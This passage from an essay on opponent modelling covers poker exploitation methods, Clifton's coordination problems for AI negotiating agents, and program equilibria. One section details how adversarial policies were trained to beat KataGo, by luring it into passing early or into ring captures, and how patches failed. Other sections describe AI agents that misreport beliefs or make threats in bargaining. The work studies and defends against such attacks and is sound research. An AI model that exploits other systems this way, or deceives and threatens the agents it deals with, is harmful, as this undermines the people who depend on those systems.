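| Restricted response to A60 | 582 | −45 | 78 |
| Near-equilibrium program | – | 0 | 56 |

A60 was a failed experiment that played very badly, yet the best responses to the other six programs all lost to it. Plain best responses would do far worse against a perfect opponent than against these programs. Johanson and colleagues' graphs for two of these responses show possible losses of several thousand a hand, many times what a player loses by always folding.

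The restricted responses were much safer, but the averages suggest that they help mainly when a player knows whom it is facing. The near-equilibrium program, which had no model of any opponent, averaged 56, and three of the seven restricted responses averaged less. Johanson and colleagues therefore built a player that switched among four responses according to how a match was going, and tested it in 1,000-hand matches against two programs it had no models of. It won more than the near-equilibrium program did when it used restricted responses, but played poorly when it used plain best responses.

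### When the model rests on little evidence

The theorem about restricted responses concerns play against the model, and the real opponent may differ from it. Johanson and Bowling (2009), in *Data Biased Robust Counter Strategies*, tested this with an opponent that played slightly too aggressively. As *p* rose, the responses won more from the model but began to do markedly worse against the real opponent, which is a fairly clean Goodhart effect. When the model came from fewer than 100,000 games, raising *p* made the responses both more exploitable and less profitable.

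Johanson and Bowling attributed the problem to using a single level of trust, *p*, for the whole game. A model may be based on thousands of observations of an opponent's first bet but none of its play in some rare situation. Their *data biased response* instead sets a separate level of trust for each situation. In one version, the level is *n*/(1 + *n*), where *n* is the number of times the agent has seen the opponent act there. Trust is 1/2 after one observation and 10/11 after ten. With no observations, trust is 0, and the agent assumes the opponent will play whatever is worst for the agent. This version did not overfit, even with no further cap on trust.

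They also proved that this formula amounts to choosing the strategy with the best worst case over a set of priors. The agent plays an ordinary best response if the set contains one prior, and an equilibrium strategy if it contains every possible prior. Using a set of priors lets Ann treat a guess about someone differently from a belief based on long acquaintance, which a single prior could not do. An agent that considers many priors will rely less on the guess, because the priors disagree more when there is less evidence.

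### Risking only what the opponent has given away

A player who uses a restricted response risks a loss in every round. Sam Ganzfried and Tuomas Sandholm (2015) studied a stricter standard in *Safe Opponent Exploitation*. *Safe Opponent Exploitation For Epsilon Equilibrium Strategies* (Jeary and Turrini, 2023) defines it as trying to profit from the opponent's mistakes while still guaranteeing oneself at least the value of the game in expectation.

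Ann can do this by keeping a running total that starts at zero. After each round, she works out what her strategy would earn on average against the action Bob took, subtracts the value of the game, and adds the result to the total. In the next round, she may use any strategy whose exploitability is no greater than the total.

Under this rule, Ann can never exploit Bob in rock-paper-scissors. She must start with the even mix, which averages 0 against every action, so her balance stays at zero even if Bob plays Rock forever. But suppose Bob sometimes fumbles and shows no sign, which loses him 1 whatever Ann plays. After one fumble her balance is 1. She can then play pure Paper for one round, or play the mix of Rock and Paper for three rounds, risking 1/3 in each. If Bob replies perfectly, either choice returns her balance to zero.

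The account has to record average winnings, not actual ones. With the even mix, Ann wins a third of her rounds by luck. If she gambled those winnings without making up for her unlucky losses, she would fall behind on average against a good player.

The same idea would have protected her from the swindler who keeps twelve deals and breaks the thirteenth. A broken deal costs twice the stake, so if she had risked only the 12 she had gained, she would have staked 6 and finished even instead of 188 down. Strictly applied, though, the rule would have stopped her from making the first deal, because her balance was zero. She would have had to start by risking a little of her own money.

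### Opponents who know the belief or plant it

These calculations assume a perfect opponent in order to measure risk, but some real opponents come close. If Bob knows that Ann expects Rock and will play her best response, he can infer that she will play Paper without seeing her strategy. He can then play Scissors and win every round until she changes her mind.

Bob can also lead Ann to believe that he favors Rock. Suppose Ann plays the even mix while she watches him. Bob can play mostly Rock for forty rounds without losing on average, since every action does equally well against the even mix. When she switches to Paper to exploit his habit, he beats her by switching to Scissors.

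Li and Huang (2026), in *Agents That Certify Their Own Exploits*, tested a defence against this trick in Leduc hold'em, a very small poker game used in research. Their program starts with an equilibrium strategy and counts the opponent's actions. It treats a deviation from equilibrium as real only when the evidence is statistically strong, and then assumes the smallest deviation that fits the data. It then computes restricted responses. Before using one, it calculates exactly how much a perfect opponent could win against it, and rejects it if that amount exceeds a limit, usually 0.15 chips per hand.

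In one test, the opponent displayed a strong false pattern and then switched to the best reply to whatever the program was playing. The program lost an average of 0.009 chips per hand with the limit and 1.25 without it. The limit protects the program even if its model of the opponent is completely wrong, because the program checks the finished strategy and not the reasoning that produced it. But the limit applies to each hand separately, so over 800 hands it would permit an expected loss of up to 120 chips, while Ganzfried and Sandholm's standard permits none.

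Caution also reduced the program's winnings substantially. Against 24 flawed opponents, it ended up winning 0.21 chips per hand on average, while a player with perfect knowledge would have won 1.17. It gained reliably from only 13 of them. In a larger version of the game, three opponents made isolated blunders worth at least 1.30 chips per hand to a player who knew about them. The program won nothing from these blunders in 800 hands, because the situations came up too rarely for it to confirm the pattern.

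An agent could try to optimise less hard. One proposal, the *quantilizer*, picks at random from the highest-scoring options. Manheim thinks that such methods can prevent accidental over-optimisation but do not protect an agent from others who set out to exploit it. Even without an exploiter, they may help very little. In the example where Ann could stake up to 100 and lost half her stake on average, picking at random from the top tenth of stakes would lead her to stake 95 on average and lose 47.5 instead of 50.

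### Adversarial policies in Go

Li and Huang's check requires a game small enough for a computer to find the perfect reply. Go has about 10^172 possible positions, so researchers can't calculate how exploitable a Go program is and can only look for an opponent that beats it.

Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, did this with KataGo, then the strongest publicly available Go program. KataGo had learned by self-play, and when it looks ahead it predicts its opponent's moves with its own neural network, in effect believing that the opponent plays as it would. Wang and colleagues trained adversaries in games against a frozen copy of KataGo and let them consult KataGo's network to predict its moves. This gave the adversaries a good model of KataGo, whose own model of them was poor.

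The first adversary tricked KataGo into passing too early, which ended the game while the adversary was ahead on points. It won 99.9 per cent of games when KataGo did no searching, and its training took 0.13 per cent of the computing power used to train KataGo. A hand-written rule about passing stopped it completely. Wang and colleagues then trained a second adversary against the patched program. It lured KataGo into forming a large ring of stones and then captured the ring. This adversary also beat the unpatched program:

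| Positions KataGo searched per move | Adversary's win rate |
|---|---|
| None | 100% |
| 4,096 | 97.3% |
| 1 million | 82% |
| 10 million | 72% |

Wang and colleagues estimate that KataGo was already much stronger than the best human players when searching 4,096 positions per move. In the games it lost, its estimated chance of winning was typically above 99 per cent for most of the game, and often did not fall until one move before the capture. These estimates had been reliable against ordinary opponents but failed once an adversary had searched for positions where they were wrong, which is the adversarial variant of Goodhart's law.

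The adversary was also a specialist, and it lost to human amateurs. It predicted the moves of two other superhuman programs as if they were KataGo's, and won only 6.1 and 3.5 per cent of its games against them. Like the best responses in poker, it did badly when its model of its opponent was wrong. But the weakness it had found was more general. A Go expert on the team learned to exploit it by studying the game records, and beat a top-ranked KataGo bot in more than 90 per cent of games.

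KataGo's developers responded in December 2022 by starting a small share of its training games from ring positions. The original adversary soon won almost nothing. After further training, it won 47 per cent of games against the improved program at 4,096 positions per move. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested three defences, and newly trained adversaries beat all of them:

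- *More training on ring positions.* A new adversary used a different trick, in which KataGo gave away two stones for no reason, and won 91 per cent of games against the version from December 2023. Another used a larger ring to win 56 per cent against the version from May 2024, even when KataGo searched 65,536 positions per move.
- *Nine rounds of alternating attack and defence.* The final program could beat the adversaries from all the earlier rounds. A new one won 81 per cent of games against it at 512 positions per move, with less than 5 per cent of the computing power that had gone into the program.
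- *A different kind of neural network.* The researchers' website, *Adversarial policies in Go*, describes a program built on a vision transformer that played just below superhuman level. The original ring attack still worked against it.

The extra training made later versions of KataGo harder to exploit. Adversaries needed more training or won less often, particularly when the program searched deeply. But the extra training had prepared the program for exploits its trainers already knew about, and the next adversary trained against the updated program.

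The cautious poker methods fall back on an equilibrium strategy when the evidence is weak, but nobody has one for Go. Jeary and Turrini raise the same problem for no-limit poker, where programs compute equilibria only for simplified versions of the game. *Safe and Robust Subgame Exploitation in Imperfect Information Games* (2024) proposes a weaker standard for such cases, under which adapting to an opponent should not make a strategy more exploitable. A program that met this standard could still have a weakness like KataGo's before it adapted to anyone.

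### Iterated regret minimisation

The computer scientists Joseph Halpern and Rafael Pass suggested a cautious way to reason about other players without assigning probabilities to what they will do. In *iterated regret minimisation*, one keeps only the strategies with the smallest worst-case regret, recalculates the regrets in the smaller game, and repeats until no more strategies are eliminated.

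In the version of the Traveler's Dilemma with two AI agents, this gives a much better result than common belief in rationality, which led both agents to choose the lowest quality. Choosing 0 against an agent that chooses 7 earns 6 less than the best reply, so 0 has a worst regret of 6. The table gives the worst regret for each quality.

| Own quality | 7 | 6 | 5 | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
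| First round | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
| Second round | 3 | 3 | 3 | 2 | 3 | – | – | – |

The first round leaves qualities 3 to 7, and the second leaves only 4. If both agents choose 4, each gets 6, compared with 2 if both choose 0. In Basu's original game, two travellers each claim between 2 and 100, with a bonus and penalty of 2, and the same procedure gives 97.

The agents do well here partly because they don't choose the best reply to what they could predict. An agent that knew the other would choose 4 would get 7 by choosing 3. The procedure still relies on a belief about the other agent, because the second round assumes that it has also minimised its regret. An agent that chooses 4 against one that chooses 0 gets nothing, though it would have got only 2 by choosing 0 as well.

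### Which errors to guard against

Every cautious method has a setting that somebody must choose, such as *p* in a restricted response, Li and Huang's limit of 0.15, or the set of priors. A player with a long record can test different settings against it, as the poker researchers did, but one who meets a stranger once must choose a setting by judging how wrong she might be about him, which is another belief she can't check.

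Minimax regret has no such setting, but its recommendation depends on which options are available. In the stag hunt it selects Hare. Suppose Ann could also rob Bob's hut. If he is away hunting the stag, she gets 7. If he is nearby hunting hares, he catches her and she gets −5. Adding this option raises Hare's worst regret from 1 to 4, while Stag's stays at 3. Robbery's worst regret is 8, so the rule now selects Stag. It is hard to justify letting an option Ann rejects change her choice between the other two.

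### Caution outside zero-sum games

Most of the evidence for cautious play comes from zero-sum games, where a player's worst outcome is her opponent's best. In other games, the safe choice can rule out cooperation. If Ann and Bob both play maximin, they hunt hares every day and get 3 each, when they could have had 4 each by hunting the stag together. They would do the same if the stag were worth 100 to each of them and a hare 1, each giving up 99 a day to avoid risking 1.

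Ganzfried (2022), in *Safe Equilibrium*, objects that maximin assumes the other players try to minimise one's payoff, even against their own interests, and that it leads to overly conservative play. His alternative assumes they act rationally with a stated probability and could otherwise do anything. In the stag hunt, both hunters can then choose Stag as long as each thinks the other has less than a 1/4 chance of acting arbitrarily. This is equivalent to the earlier threshold of 3/4, so whether Ann should be cautious still depends on what she believes about Bob.

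Maximin counts against Stag, but exploitability does not. If Bob knew that Ann was going to hunt the stag, his best reply would be to join her, and she would get 4, more than she would get from the safe choice. The danger is that Bob doesn't know her plan and hunts hares to be safe. She would therefore do better to make sure he knows it, whereas in poker she protects herself by hiding her intentions and limiting her bets.

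## The case for agreeing on conventions and priors in advance

If Ann and Bob had agreed the evening before to hunt the stag, neither would have to guess what the other would do. In 2020 Jesse Clifton, a researcher at the Center on Long-Term Risk, argued that companies that build AI agents need such agreements. Suppose two companies each train an agent to negotiate for them and release it without consulting each other. Clifton assumes that each agent faithfully pursues what its company wants, so any failure must come from how the agents interact. Two problems remain. The *equilibrium selection problem* is that the agents may each play their part in a different equilibrium. The *prior selection problem* is that they may start from different beliefs about things neither can observe, such as whether the other is bluffing. Neither company can solve these problems by improving only its own agent,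 because the right behaviour depends on how the other company built its agent.

### Two fair agents that collide

Clifton illustrates equilibrium selection with a repeated game of Chicken, in which two drivers head towards each other and each can swerve or go straight. The payoffs below are consistent with the averages he gives, but the values of 0 when both swerve and −10 for a crash are illustrative.

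| | Driver 2: Swerve | Driver 2: Straight |
|---|---|---|
| Driver 1: Swerve | 0, 0 | −1.5, 2 |
| Driver 1: Straight | 5, −1 | −10, −10 |

Driver 1 can guarantee an average payoff of at least −1.5 by always swerving, and driver 2 can guarantee at least −1 the same way. If the game never ends and the drivers are patient, any feasible pair of average payoffs above these can be an equilibrium outcome. The drivers follow a fixed pattern, and if one departs from it, the other punishes him by going straight for a long time.

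Several patterns are arguably fair. If the drivers take turns going straight, driver 1 averages 1.75 and driver 2 averages 0.5. If driver 2 goes straight twelve times for every seven times driver 1 does, each averages about 0.9. Clifton adds that driver 2 might demand more because she can hurt driver 1 more than he can hurt her.

Suppose one company trains driver 1 to take turns and the other trains driver 2 to equalise payoffs. Each agent would have done well in tests against copies of itself. But when they play each other for 38 rounds, they crash 12 times and both swerve 7 times, and each averages about −2.7, which is worse than always giving way. If each then treats the other's moves as cheating and starts to punish, they crash in every round.

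Even if the companies agree that taking turns is fair, they also need to agree on who goes straight first. If each agent expects to go straight in the first round, they crash in every odd round and both swerve in every even one, for an average payoff of −5.

### A threat carried out by mistake

To illustrate prior selection, Clifton describes a threatener who demands something from a target and may be either committed to carrying out the threat or bluffing. Suppose the target loses 2 if it gives in and 10 if the threat is carried out. Suppose also that a bluffer would make the same threat, so the target learns nothing from it about whether the threatener is committed. If the target thinks the threatener is committed with probability *p*, its expected loss from refusing is 10*p*, so it gives in only if *p* is above 0.2.

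Carrying out the threat is the worst outcome for the threatener too, so a committed threatener makes the threat only if it expects the target to give in. To predict whether the target will give in, it needs a belief about the target's *p*.

| Target's *p* | What the threatener thinks it is | What a committed threatener does | Target's loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.3 | Threatens, is refused, carries out the threat | 10 |
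| 0.1 | 0.1 | Makes no threat | 0 |
| 0.3 | 0.3 | Threatens, and the target gives in | 2 |
| 0.3 | 0.1 | Makes no threat | 0 |

In the first row, both agents choose the best response to their beliefs. The target expects to lose 1 if it refuses and 2 if it gives in, and the threatener expects an easy gain. But one of the threatener's higher-order beliefs is wrong, and it finds this out only after it has committed itself.

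A shared prior prevents this if both know that they share it, because the threatener then predicts the target's choice with the same number the target uses. The number doesn't have to be accurate. If both use 0.1, a committed threatener stays silent even if half of all such threateners are committed. The two numbers can also differ, as long as they fall on the same side of 0.2. But 0.19 and 0.21 lead to the same disaster as 0.1 and 0.3, because both pairs straddle 0.2.

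### Why shared evidence may not be enough

Agents that have seen the same evidence can still reach different beliefs. Suppose two companies' agents both know of 17 earlier threats that the target refused, 3 of which the threatener carried out. One uses the plain share, 3/17, or about 0.18. The other uses a standard correction for small samples that adds one imaginary case of each kind, which gives 4/19, or about 0.21. Both methods are respectable, but if the target uses the first and the threatener assumes that it uses the second, the threatener carries out the threat.

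More evidence would bring these two estimates together. In other cases more evidence doesn't help, as Clifton shows in *Weak identifiability and its consequences in strategic settings*. His example is the ultimatum game, in which a proposer offers a responder a share of a pot of money, and both get nothing if the responder refuses. Suppose a responder has always refused offers below a fifth of the pot. It may mainly dislike unfair offers, or mainly want a reputation that will bring better offers later. In Clifton's model, both explanations predict the same choices in every game on record, so more records of the same kind cannot show which is right.

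The two explanations lead to different predictions once everybody knows there will be no later games. A responder who mainly dislikes unfairness then accepts anything above 0.15 of the pot, while one who mainly wanted a reputation accepts anything above 0.05. A proposer who gives the reputation explanation a probability of 0.9 does best to offer just over 0.05, because it expects 0.855 of the pot, slightly more than the 0.85 it could get by offering just over 0.15. If the responder in fact mainly dislikes unfairness, it refuses and both get nothing. The proposer's belief had correctly predicted every earlier choice, so this is an extremal Goodhart effect, and only a better prior would have prevented it.

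### Clifton's remedies

Clifton lists three remedies, which require progressively less agreement between the companies:

- They build a single agent together.
- They build separate agents whose strategies form one equilibrium that both companies accept.
- They agree only on procedures for choosing an equilibrium and forming a common prior, for use in encounters that could become destructive.

Under the third remedy, the companies might agree on a formula that measures how well a probability fits the evidence both agents have seen. In a dangerous encounter, both agents adopt the probability that fits best. With the 17 earlier threats, minimising the average squared error gives 3/17. The threatener can see that the target will refuse, so it makes no threat.

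Stating their beliefs and using the average would be simpler, but the agents have a reason to lie. Suppose both really believe 0.3. If the target reports 0, the average is 0.15, and the threatener gains nothing by threatening. The threatener, in turn, has an incentive to exaggerate. Clifton's formula avoids the problem because it uses only evidence that both can see. He leaves open how agents in a particular encounter would decide when to use the procedure.

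Agents may also disagree about what the options are or what each outcome is worth, not just about probabilities. Clifton (2021), in *Collaborative game specification*, suggests that agents first exchange their models of the situation, combine them, and then play an equilibrium of the combined game. In his example, each agent sees a slightly distorted version of Chicken and plays the equilibrium with the highest total payoff in its own version. Without exchanging models, the agents crash a quarter of the time. If they average their models first, they choose the same equilibrium.

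Each agent again has an incentive to distort its report. Clifton's agents discourage this by refusing to combine models that differ too much, but honestly reported models sometimes also differ that much, so the agents sometimes fail to agree. He also accepts that the companies would have to coordinate on training their agents to follow this procedure, which is another equilibrium selection problem.

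### Is the root problem not knowing one's partner?

Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, discussed the 2020 argument with Clifton when he summarised it for his newsletter. Shah agreed that both problems are hard, but preferred to say more simply that the best action depends heavily on who one's partner is, and that an agent that is wrong about its partner can do arbitrarily badly. He worried that talk of priors and equilibria would encourage solutions that work only for ideal agents. He had in mind experiments in which agents trained with copies of themselves cooperated poorly with people. Clifton had already argued, in a footnote about that research in his 2020 post, that people's imperfections are only part of the difficulty, since two agents can each play an equilibrium strategy perfectly and still have chosen different equilibria.

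Shah also pointed out that an agent with a complete and correct belief about its partner would face neither problem. In the threat example, a threatener who knew that the target's figure was 0.1 would not have made the threat. But two agents cannot easily both have such beliefs. Ann's complete belief about Bob has to include Bob's complete belief about Ann, which includes everything Ann believes. Ann would therefore need a belief about her whole self, including that same belief. Shah first called this impossible and later "usually impossible".

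Another participant, Michael Dennis, described the usual solution. Every agent holds beliefs over one common set of possible worlds, and each world specifies the agents' states of mind and the outside facts. Higher-order beliefs then follow from the agents' beliefs over these worlds, much as they do from Harsanyi's types. The agents can have different priors, but they or their designers have to agree on the set of worlds beforehand. Clifton added that choosing a common prior also stops the regress, and that this choice is itself the prior selection problem.

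Shah also objected that if companies could coordinate closely enough for their agents to know exactly whom they were facing, they would in effect be deploying one agent. Dennis answered that companies might be able to agree on a few things but not cover every situation in advance. He also saw reasons to want many agents, such as avoiding a concentration of power.

Clifton and Shah disagree more about where to look for a solution than about the problem. Clifton's description of the problem suggests agreements between companies, while Shah's suggests building agents that can cope with partners they don't understand. Shah's description is more general because it also covers partners who make mistakes that aren't part of any equilibrium. But Clifton's gives a company more guidance about what it could usefully agree on with a competitor.

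### Disagreement over what is fair

Companies that want to agree on an equilibrium may have different ideas of fairness. *Normative Disagreement as a Challenge for Cooperative AI* (Stastny, Lyzhov and colleagues, 2021) illustrates this with two agents who each choose between a Bach and a Stravinsky concert. If both choose Bach, the first agent gets 4 and the second gets 1. If both choose Stravinsky, each gets 2. If they choose differently, both get 0.

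Three impartial principles lead to three different choices. Bach gives the higher total payoff, 5 instead of 4. Stravinsky gives the higher minimum payoff, 2 instead of 1. Another common standard of fairness is to maximise the product of the players' average payoffs, and they can do this by tossing a coin that both can see, which gives them averages of 3 and 1.5.

The agents can fail to meet even if neither is selfish. Suppose the first wants to help whoever does worse, and the second wants the highest total payoff. The first chooses Stravinsky and the second chooses Bach. Each has chosen the concert the other prefers, and both get nothing.

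Stastny and colleagues trained agents for four repeated games and then paired agents from separate training runs. In the prisoner's dilemma and a coin-collecting game, which each have one obvious way to cooperate, these pairs usually cooperated. In the concert game and a version of the coin game in which the most productive plan favours one player, scores fell slightly when both agents had learned the same standard of fairness and sharply when they had learned different ones. In the modified coin game, some agents also mistook a partner with a different standard for a cheat and punished it.

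The researchers then gave agents a set of acceptable standards instead of one. If an agent notices that its partner is following a different standard, it picks again from its own set. In the concert game, pairs of these agents failed to coordinate only when their sets had no standard in common.

But a flexible agent is easy to exploit. If the second agent will accept either concert and the first insists on Bach, they go to Bach, and the second gets 1 when it might have got 2. Each company therefore has a reason to make its agent stubborn, and perhaps to commit it before the other company commits its own. Two stubborn agents with different standards get nothing, so the companies are playing a kind of Chicken when they decide how to train their agents.

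*Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé, 2024) studies a way to reduce this damage without first settling what is fair. A safe Pareto improvement is a change in how the agents play that is certain to leave every player better off. According to *Individually incentivized safe Pareto improvements in open-source bargaining*, such changes require only weak assumptions about the players' beliefs, but all players must find every commitment credible, for instance because they can read each other's code.

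### Focal points and coordination without beliefs

People often coordinate without any agreement. Schelling argued that they do this by looking for a *focal point*, an option that stands out to everyone involved, such as Grand Central Station for two New Yorkers trying to meet. Stastny and colleagues note that games in which the players' positions are interchangeable have natural focal points, such as tossing a coin, but games like their concert example may have none.

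In *Rational Coordination Without Beliefs*, Colombo and Guala (2021) argue that players can sometimes coordinate rationally while ignoring each other's beliefs. In their example, a couple cannot reach each other by phone, and one of them has to collect the children while the other buys dinner. Her office is near the shop and his is near the nursery. It is best for both if she buys dinner and he collects the children, but the reverse is also an equilibrium, so standard game theory cannot rule it out.

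On Colombo and Guala's account, the woman reasons as follows:

1. Each of us wants the best result for himself or herself.
2. The best way for both of us to get it is for me to shop and for him to collect the children.
3. So I will shop, and he will collect the children.

Her expectation about him is a conclusion of the argument, not a premise. The obvious objection is that shopping is best for her only if he does go to the nursery. Colombo and Guala reply that rational people should use only relevant information. Reasoning about what he thinks she thinks is circular, so she should leave it out, and she can assume that he will do the same. *Coordination without meta-representation* (Colombo and Guala, 2021) presents evidence that people think about others' beliefs less often when coordinating than when competing.

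If the argument works, it avoids the Goodhart problem, because the woman is not optimising against a belief about her husband. But it applies only when one equilibrium is better for everyone than any other outcome. Colombo and Guala accept that it fails in Chicken, where no outcome is best for both drivers. They say people in that situation need something external, such as traffic lights backed by fines.

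The stag hunt meets their condition, since both hunters prefer sharing a stag to anything else, but the advice is riskier there. Suppose the couple's best split is worth 4 to each, the reverse split 3 and a mismatch 0. The woman should choose her part of the best split if she thinks the chance of her husband doing the same is above 3/7, so she can act even if she has no idea what he will do. Ann needs a probability above 3/4 that Bob will hunt the stag, because a hare is worth 3 to her whatever he does. In the valley where 70 per cent of hunters choose Stag, she would hunt the stag if she reasoned without beliefs, even though a hare has a higher expected value. This seems to conflict with their own principle, because a record of what hunters do is relevant information. The argument is most convincing when Ann has no such record and could form a belief only by reasoning in a circle.

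### Conventions and protocols for AI agents

Developers have begun to agree on some conventions, or protocols, for AI agents. *From TCP/IP to MCP* (2026) compares these protocols with the technical standards of the internet and quotes an older description of such protocols as the "rules of encounter" between agents. In the United States, the National Institute of Standards and Technology has started an AI Agent Standards Initiative, which has so far supported a concept paper on agents' identity and authorisation and a request for comments on security.

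*Externalization in LLM Agents* (2026) describes Google's A2A as the most visible protocol for communication between agents. Each agent using A2A publishes a card listing what it can do, and other agents can then hand it tasks under known terms, follow its progress and negotiate. This removes some guesswork about partners. The review also argues that agents need shared meanings for delegation, identity and status, as well as a way to send messages. But two agents can understand each other's messages and still disagree about which split is fair or how likely a threat is to be a bluff. An agreed rule for forming beliefs would have to be added to such protocols.

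Conventions can also form without a designer. The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) reports simulations in which conventions spread through whole populations of language models from local conversations alone. These conventions help agents within one population, but populations that develop separately may settle on different ones, and Clifton's problem returns when their members meet.

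A convention may also fail to last. *Indirect tipping* (2026) finds that populations of AI agents can be much easier to move from one convention to another through intermediate conventions than directly, and that some shifts are possible only that way. It concludes that somebody has to check not only that each model is safe, but also that the population's conventions are desirable and hard to manipulate. The study used identical agents and conventions with equal payoffs, so it shows little about conventions that favour one side.

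### Who would agree, and could anyone check?

Torges argues in *Coordination challenges for preventing AI conflict* that developers are better placed to solve the problem than the more far-sighted agents that may succeed them, though he does not think success is guaranteed. One reason to act early is that developers don't yet know which side of a future dispute their agents will be on. In the threat example, a target wants the agreed probability to be below 0.2, so that nobody threatens it, and a threatener wants it above 0.2. A developer that expects its agent to be in each position about equally often has less reason to fight over the number.

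Companies that expect to do well without an agreement have less reason to join. *An Economy of AI Agents* (2025) points out that market forces will drive how companies design agents, and cites experiments in which agents showed "large disparities" in their ability to get good deals. A company with a better bargaining agent would give up an advantage by accepting a common standard of fairness.

An agreed prior can also be hard to keep. Suppose two companies agree that their agents will use 0.3 in the threat example, but the target's company privately believes the right figure is 0.1. By its own estimate, it loses 2 by giving in and an average of 1 by refusing, so it has a reason to release an agent that refuses. A committed threatener that relies on the agreement then carries out its threat. An agreement on 0.1 is safer, because the threatener expects to be refused and gains nothing by threatening.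 Before signing, companies should therefore ask whether each side would still want to follow the agreed prior if it trusted its own judgement.

Checking an agent's prior would help, but the prior may not be written down anywhere. Clifton notes that the "beliefs" of an agent built on a neural network may be some complicated property of the whole network. Goldstein, in *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, argues that conflict between AI and people is likely to arise partly because AI systems are hard to interpret and their capabilities are hard to measure. A company inspecting a competitor's agent would face the same problem. An inspector could instead threaten the agent in simulations, vary how much it loses by giving in, and see when it starts to refuse. Suppose the agent would lose 10 if the threat were carried out. If it gives in when that means losing 1 but refuses when it means losing 2,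 it is behaving as if the probability of the threat being carried out were between 0.1 and 0.2. But as the ultimatum game shows, two agents can behave identically in every test and differently in a situation the tests left out.

An agreement also doesn't bind anyone outside it. Suppose Ann belongs to a group of hunters who have all promised to choose Stag, and she meets a stranger who may or may not be a member. If she thinks there is a 0.7 chance that he is, and expects non-members to hunt hares, the probability that he will choose Stag is below her threshold of 3/4, so she hunts hares too. The promise still helps her if members can recognise one another, but otherwise she is again relying on a belief about what a stranger will do.

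## The case that more capable agents will avoid the problem

AI agents might be able to inspect each other in ways that people cannot. Optimists expect advanced agents to read each other's code, prove facts about what it will do, reveal private information in ways that nobody can fake, or recognise that they reason alike. The agents' beliefs about each other would then be right when it mattered, even without an agreement in advance. Conitzer and Oesterheld describe some of these routes to cooperation as far-fetched for people but possibly suited to AI. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early researcher on AI risk, is more confident, arguing in part that because the one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma has a solution, we should expect bargaining problems to have one too.

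Suppose the players in a one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma get 3 each if both cooperate and 1 each if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 4 and the other gets 0, so each player earns 1 more by defecting, whatever the other does.

Suppose an agent faces a near-copy of itself that makes the same choice with probability *m*. Its expected payoff is 3*m* if it cooperates and *m* + 4(1 − *m*) if it defects, so cooperating looks better when *m* is above 2/3. This reasoning follows evidential decision theory, in which an agent's choice is evidence about what the other will do. Under causal decision theory, this reasoning fails because the agent's choice doesn't cause the copy's. Nate Soares, another AI safety researcher, holds that agents who take such parallels into account will earn more than those who don't. But agents that can read each other's code don't need to settle this dispute,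 because one program's code can then causally affect the other's action.

### Programs that read each other's code

In a *program game*, Ann and Bob each submit a computer program, and each program can read the other's code before it cooperates or defects. A *program equilibrium* is a pair of programs such that neither player could gain by submitting a different one.

The simplest cooperative program cooperates if the other program is an exact copy of it, and otherwise defects. If both players submit it, each gets 3. If Ann submits it and Bob submits anything else, her program defects and he gets at most 1. But if two developers write the same idea in slightly different code, the programs won't match, so both will defect and each player will get 1.

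In 2019 Caspar Oesterheld proposed a program without this weakness. It cooperates with a small probability, say 0.01. Otherwise it simulates the opponent's program playing against it and copies the move it makes. When two such programs meet, the first simulates the second, which simulates the first, and so on. Each has a 1 per cent chance of stopping the chain by cooperating, so the chain is a hundred programs long on average. The last program cooperates and each earlier one copies it, back to the start, so both players get 3.

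Bob cannot gain by exploiting this. If his program cooperates with probability *c*, Ann's cooperates with probability 0.01 + 0.99*c*, and he averages 1.03 + 1.97*c*, so he does best by always cooperating. The developers don't need to write the same code or even choose the same small probability. Oesterheld (2022) showed in *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria* that his program also cooperates with programs that cooperate only if they can prove that their opponent will.

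In this game, the optimists have a very good case, because Ann hardly needs to know what Bob will submit. If he submits a program that always defects, Oesterheld's program earns her 0.99, compared with 1 for defecting. If he submits Oesterheld's program too, it earns her 3, compared with 1.03 for defecting. If those are his only options, she should use Oesterheld's program even when she thinks there is only a 1 per cent chance that he will.

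### Choosing which program to submit

The case is weaker in other games. With three players, each program has two opponents to simulate. *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (2024) points out that each simulation then starts almost two more on average, so the number of simulations grows exponentially. Oesterheld's method extends to two-player games in general, but there the programs in effect simulate a repeated game, and someone still has to choose among its many equilibria.

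DiGiovanni and colleagues show how this can go wrong when programs read each other perfectly. Two AI assistants have to agree on a meeting time for their owners, Ann and Bob. Slot 1 is worth 3 to Ann and 1 to Bob, slot 2 is worth 1 to Ann and 3 to Bob, and slot 3 is worth 1 to each. If the assistants choose different slots, there is no meeting and both owners get 0.

An owner can submit a *firm* program, which always chooses that owner's favourite slot. A *flexible* program does the same unless it detects that the other program is firm, and then it chooses the other owner's favourite. Suppose Ann thinks Bob's program is flexible with probability 0.4 and firm otherwise. A firm program gives her an expected payoff of 3 × 0.4 = 1.2, and always choosing slot 2 gives her 1, so she submits a firm one. If Bob reasons the same way, both programs are firm and both owners get 0.

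Each program could read the other's code, but Ann and Bob had already fixed what the programs would do. They had each chosen a program by optimising against a belief about which program the other would submit, and they were mistaken. They would have chosen an action in the same way, so letting the programs read code only moved the choice to an earlier stage.

### Best before the facts and best after them

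Anthony DiGiovanni, who led that work, had made the general point in 2023 that a strategy can be the best available given what an agent knows when it chooses (*ex ante*) without being the best given what then happens (*ex post*). Ann's firm program was best *ex ante*, although she would have got 1 instead of 0 by giving way. A destructive conflict always leaves both sides worse off than some deal they could have made, but that doesn't mean either side was foolish or that cleverer agents would have avoided the conflict.

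DiGiovanni thinks smart agents will probably avoid catastrophic conflict, but he objects to particular arguments for being confident about it. One is that agents who could verify each other's strength would settle instead of fighting. Suppose two agents are disputing something worth 10, each would win a fight half the time, and the damage from fighting would be 2 for each, win or lose. A fight is then worth 3 to each on average. If they can prove all this to each other, neither can bluff about its strength. But any split that gives each side between 3 and 7 is better for both than fighting, and the facts they have verified don't determine which split they choose. Both may still commit to demanding 7 and end up fighting.

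DiGiovanni therefore separates two kinds of problem. In a *collective action problem*, such as the stag hunt, the agents agree on which outcome they want and need a way to reach it. Greater capability should help, as Oesterheld's program does. In a *bargaining problem*, the agents want different outcomes, and their demands conflict. A more capable agent faces more capable opponents, so it isn't obvious that capability helps.

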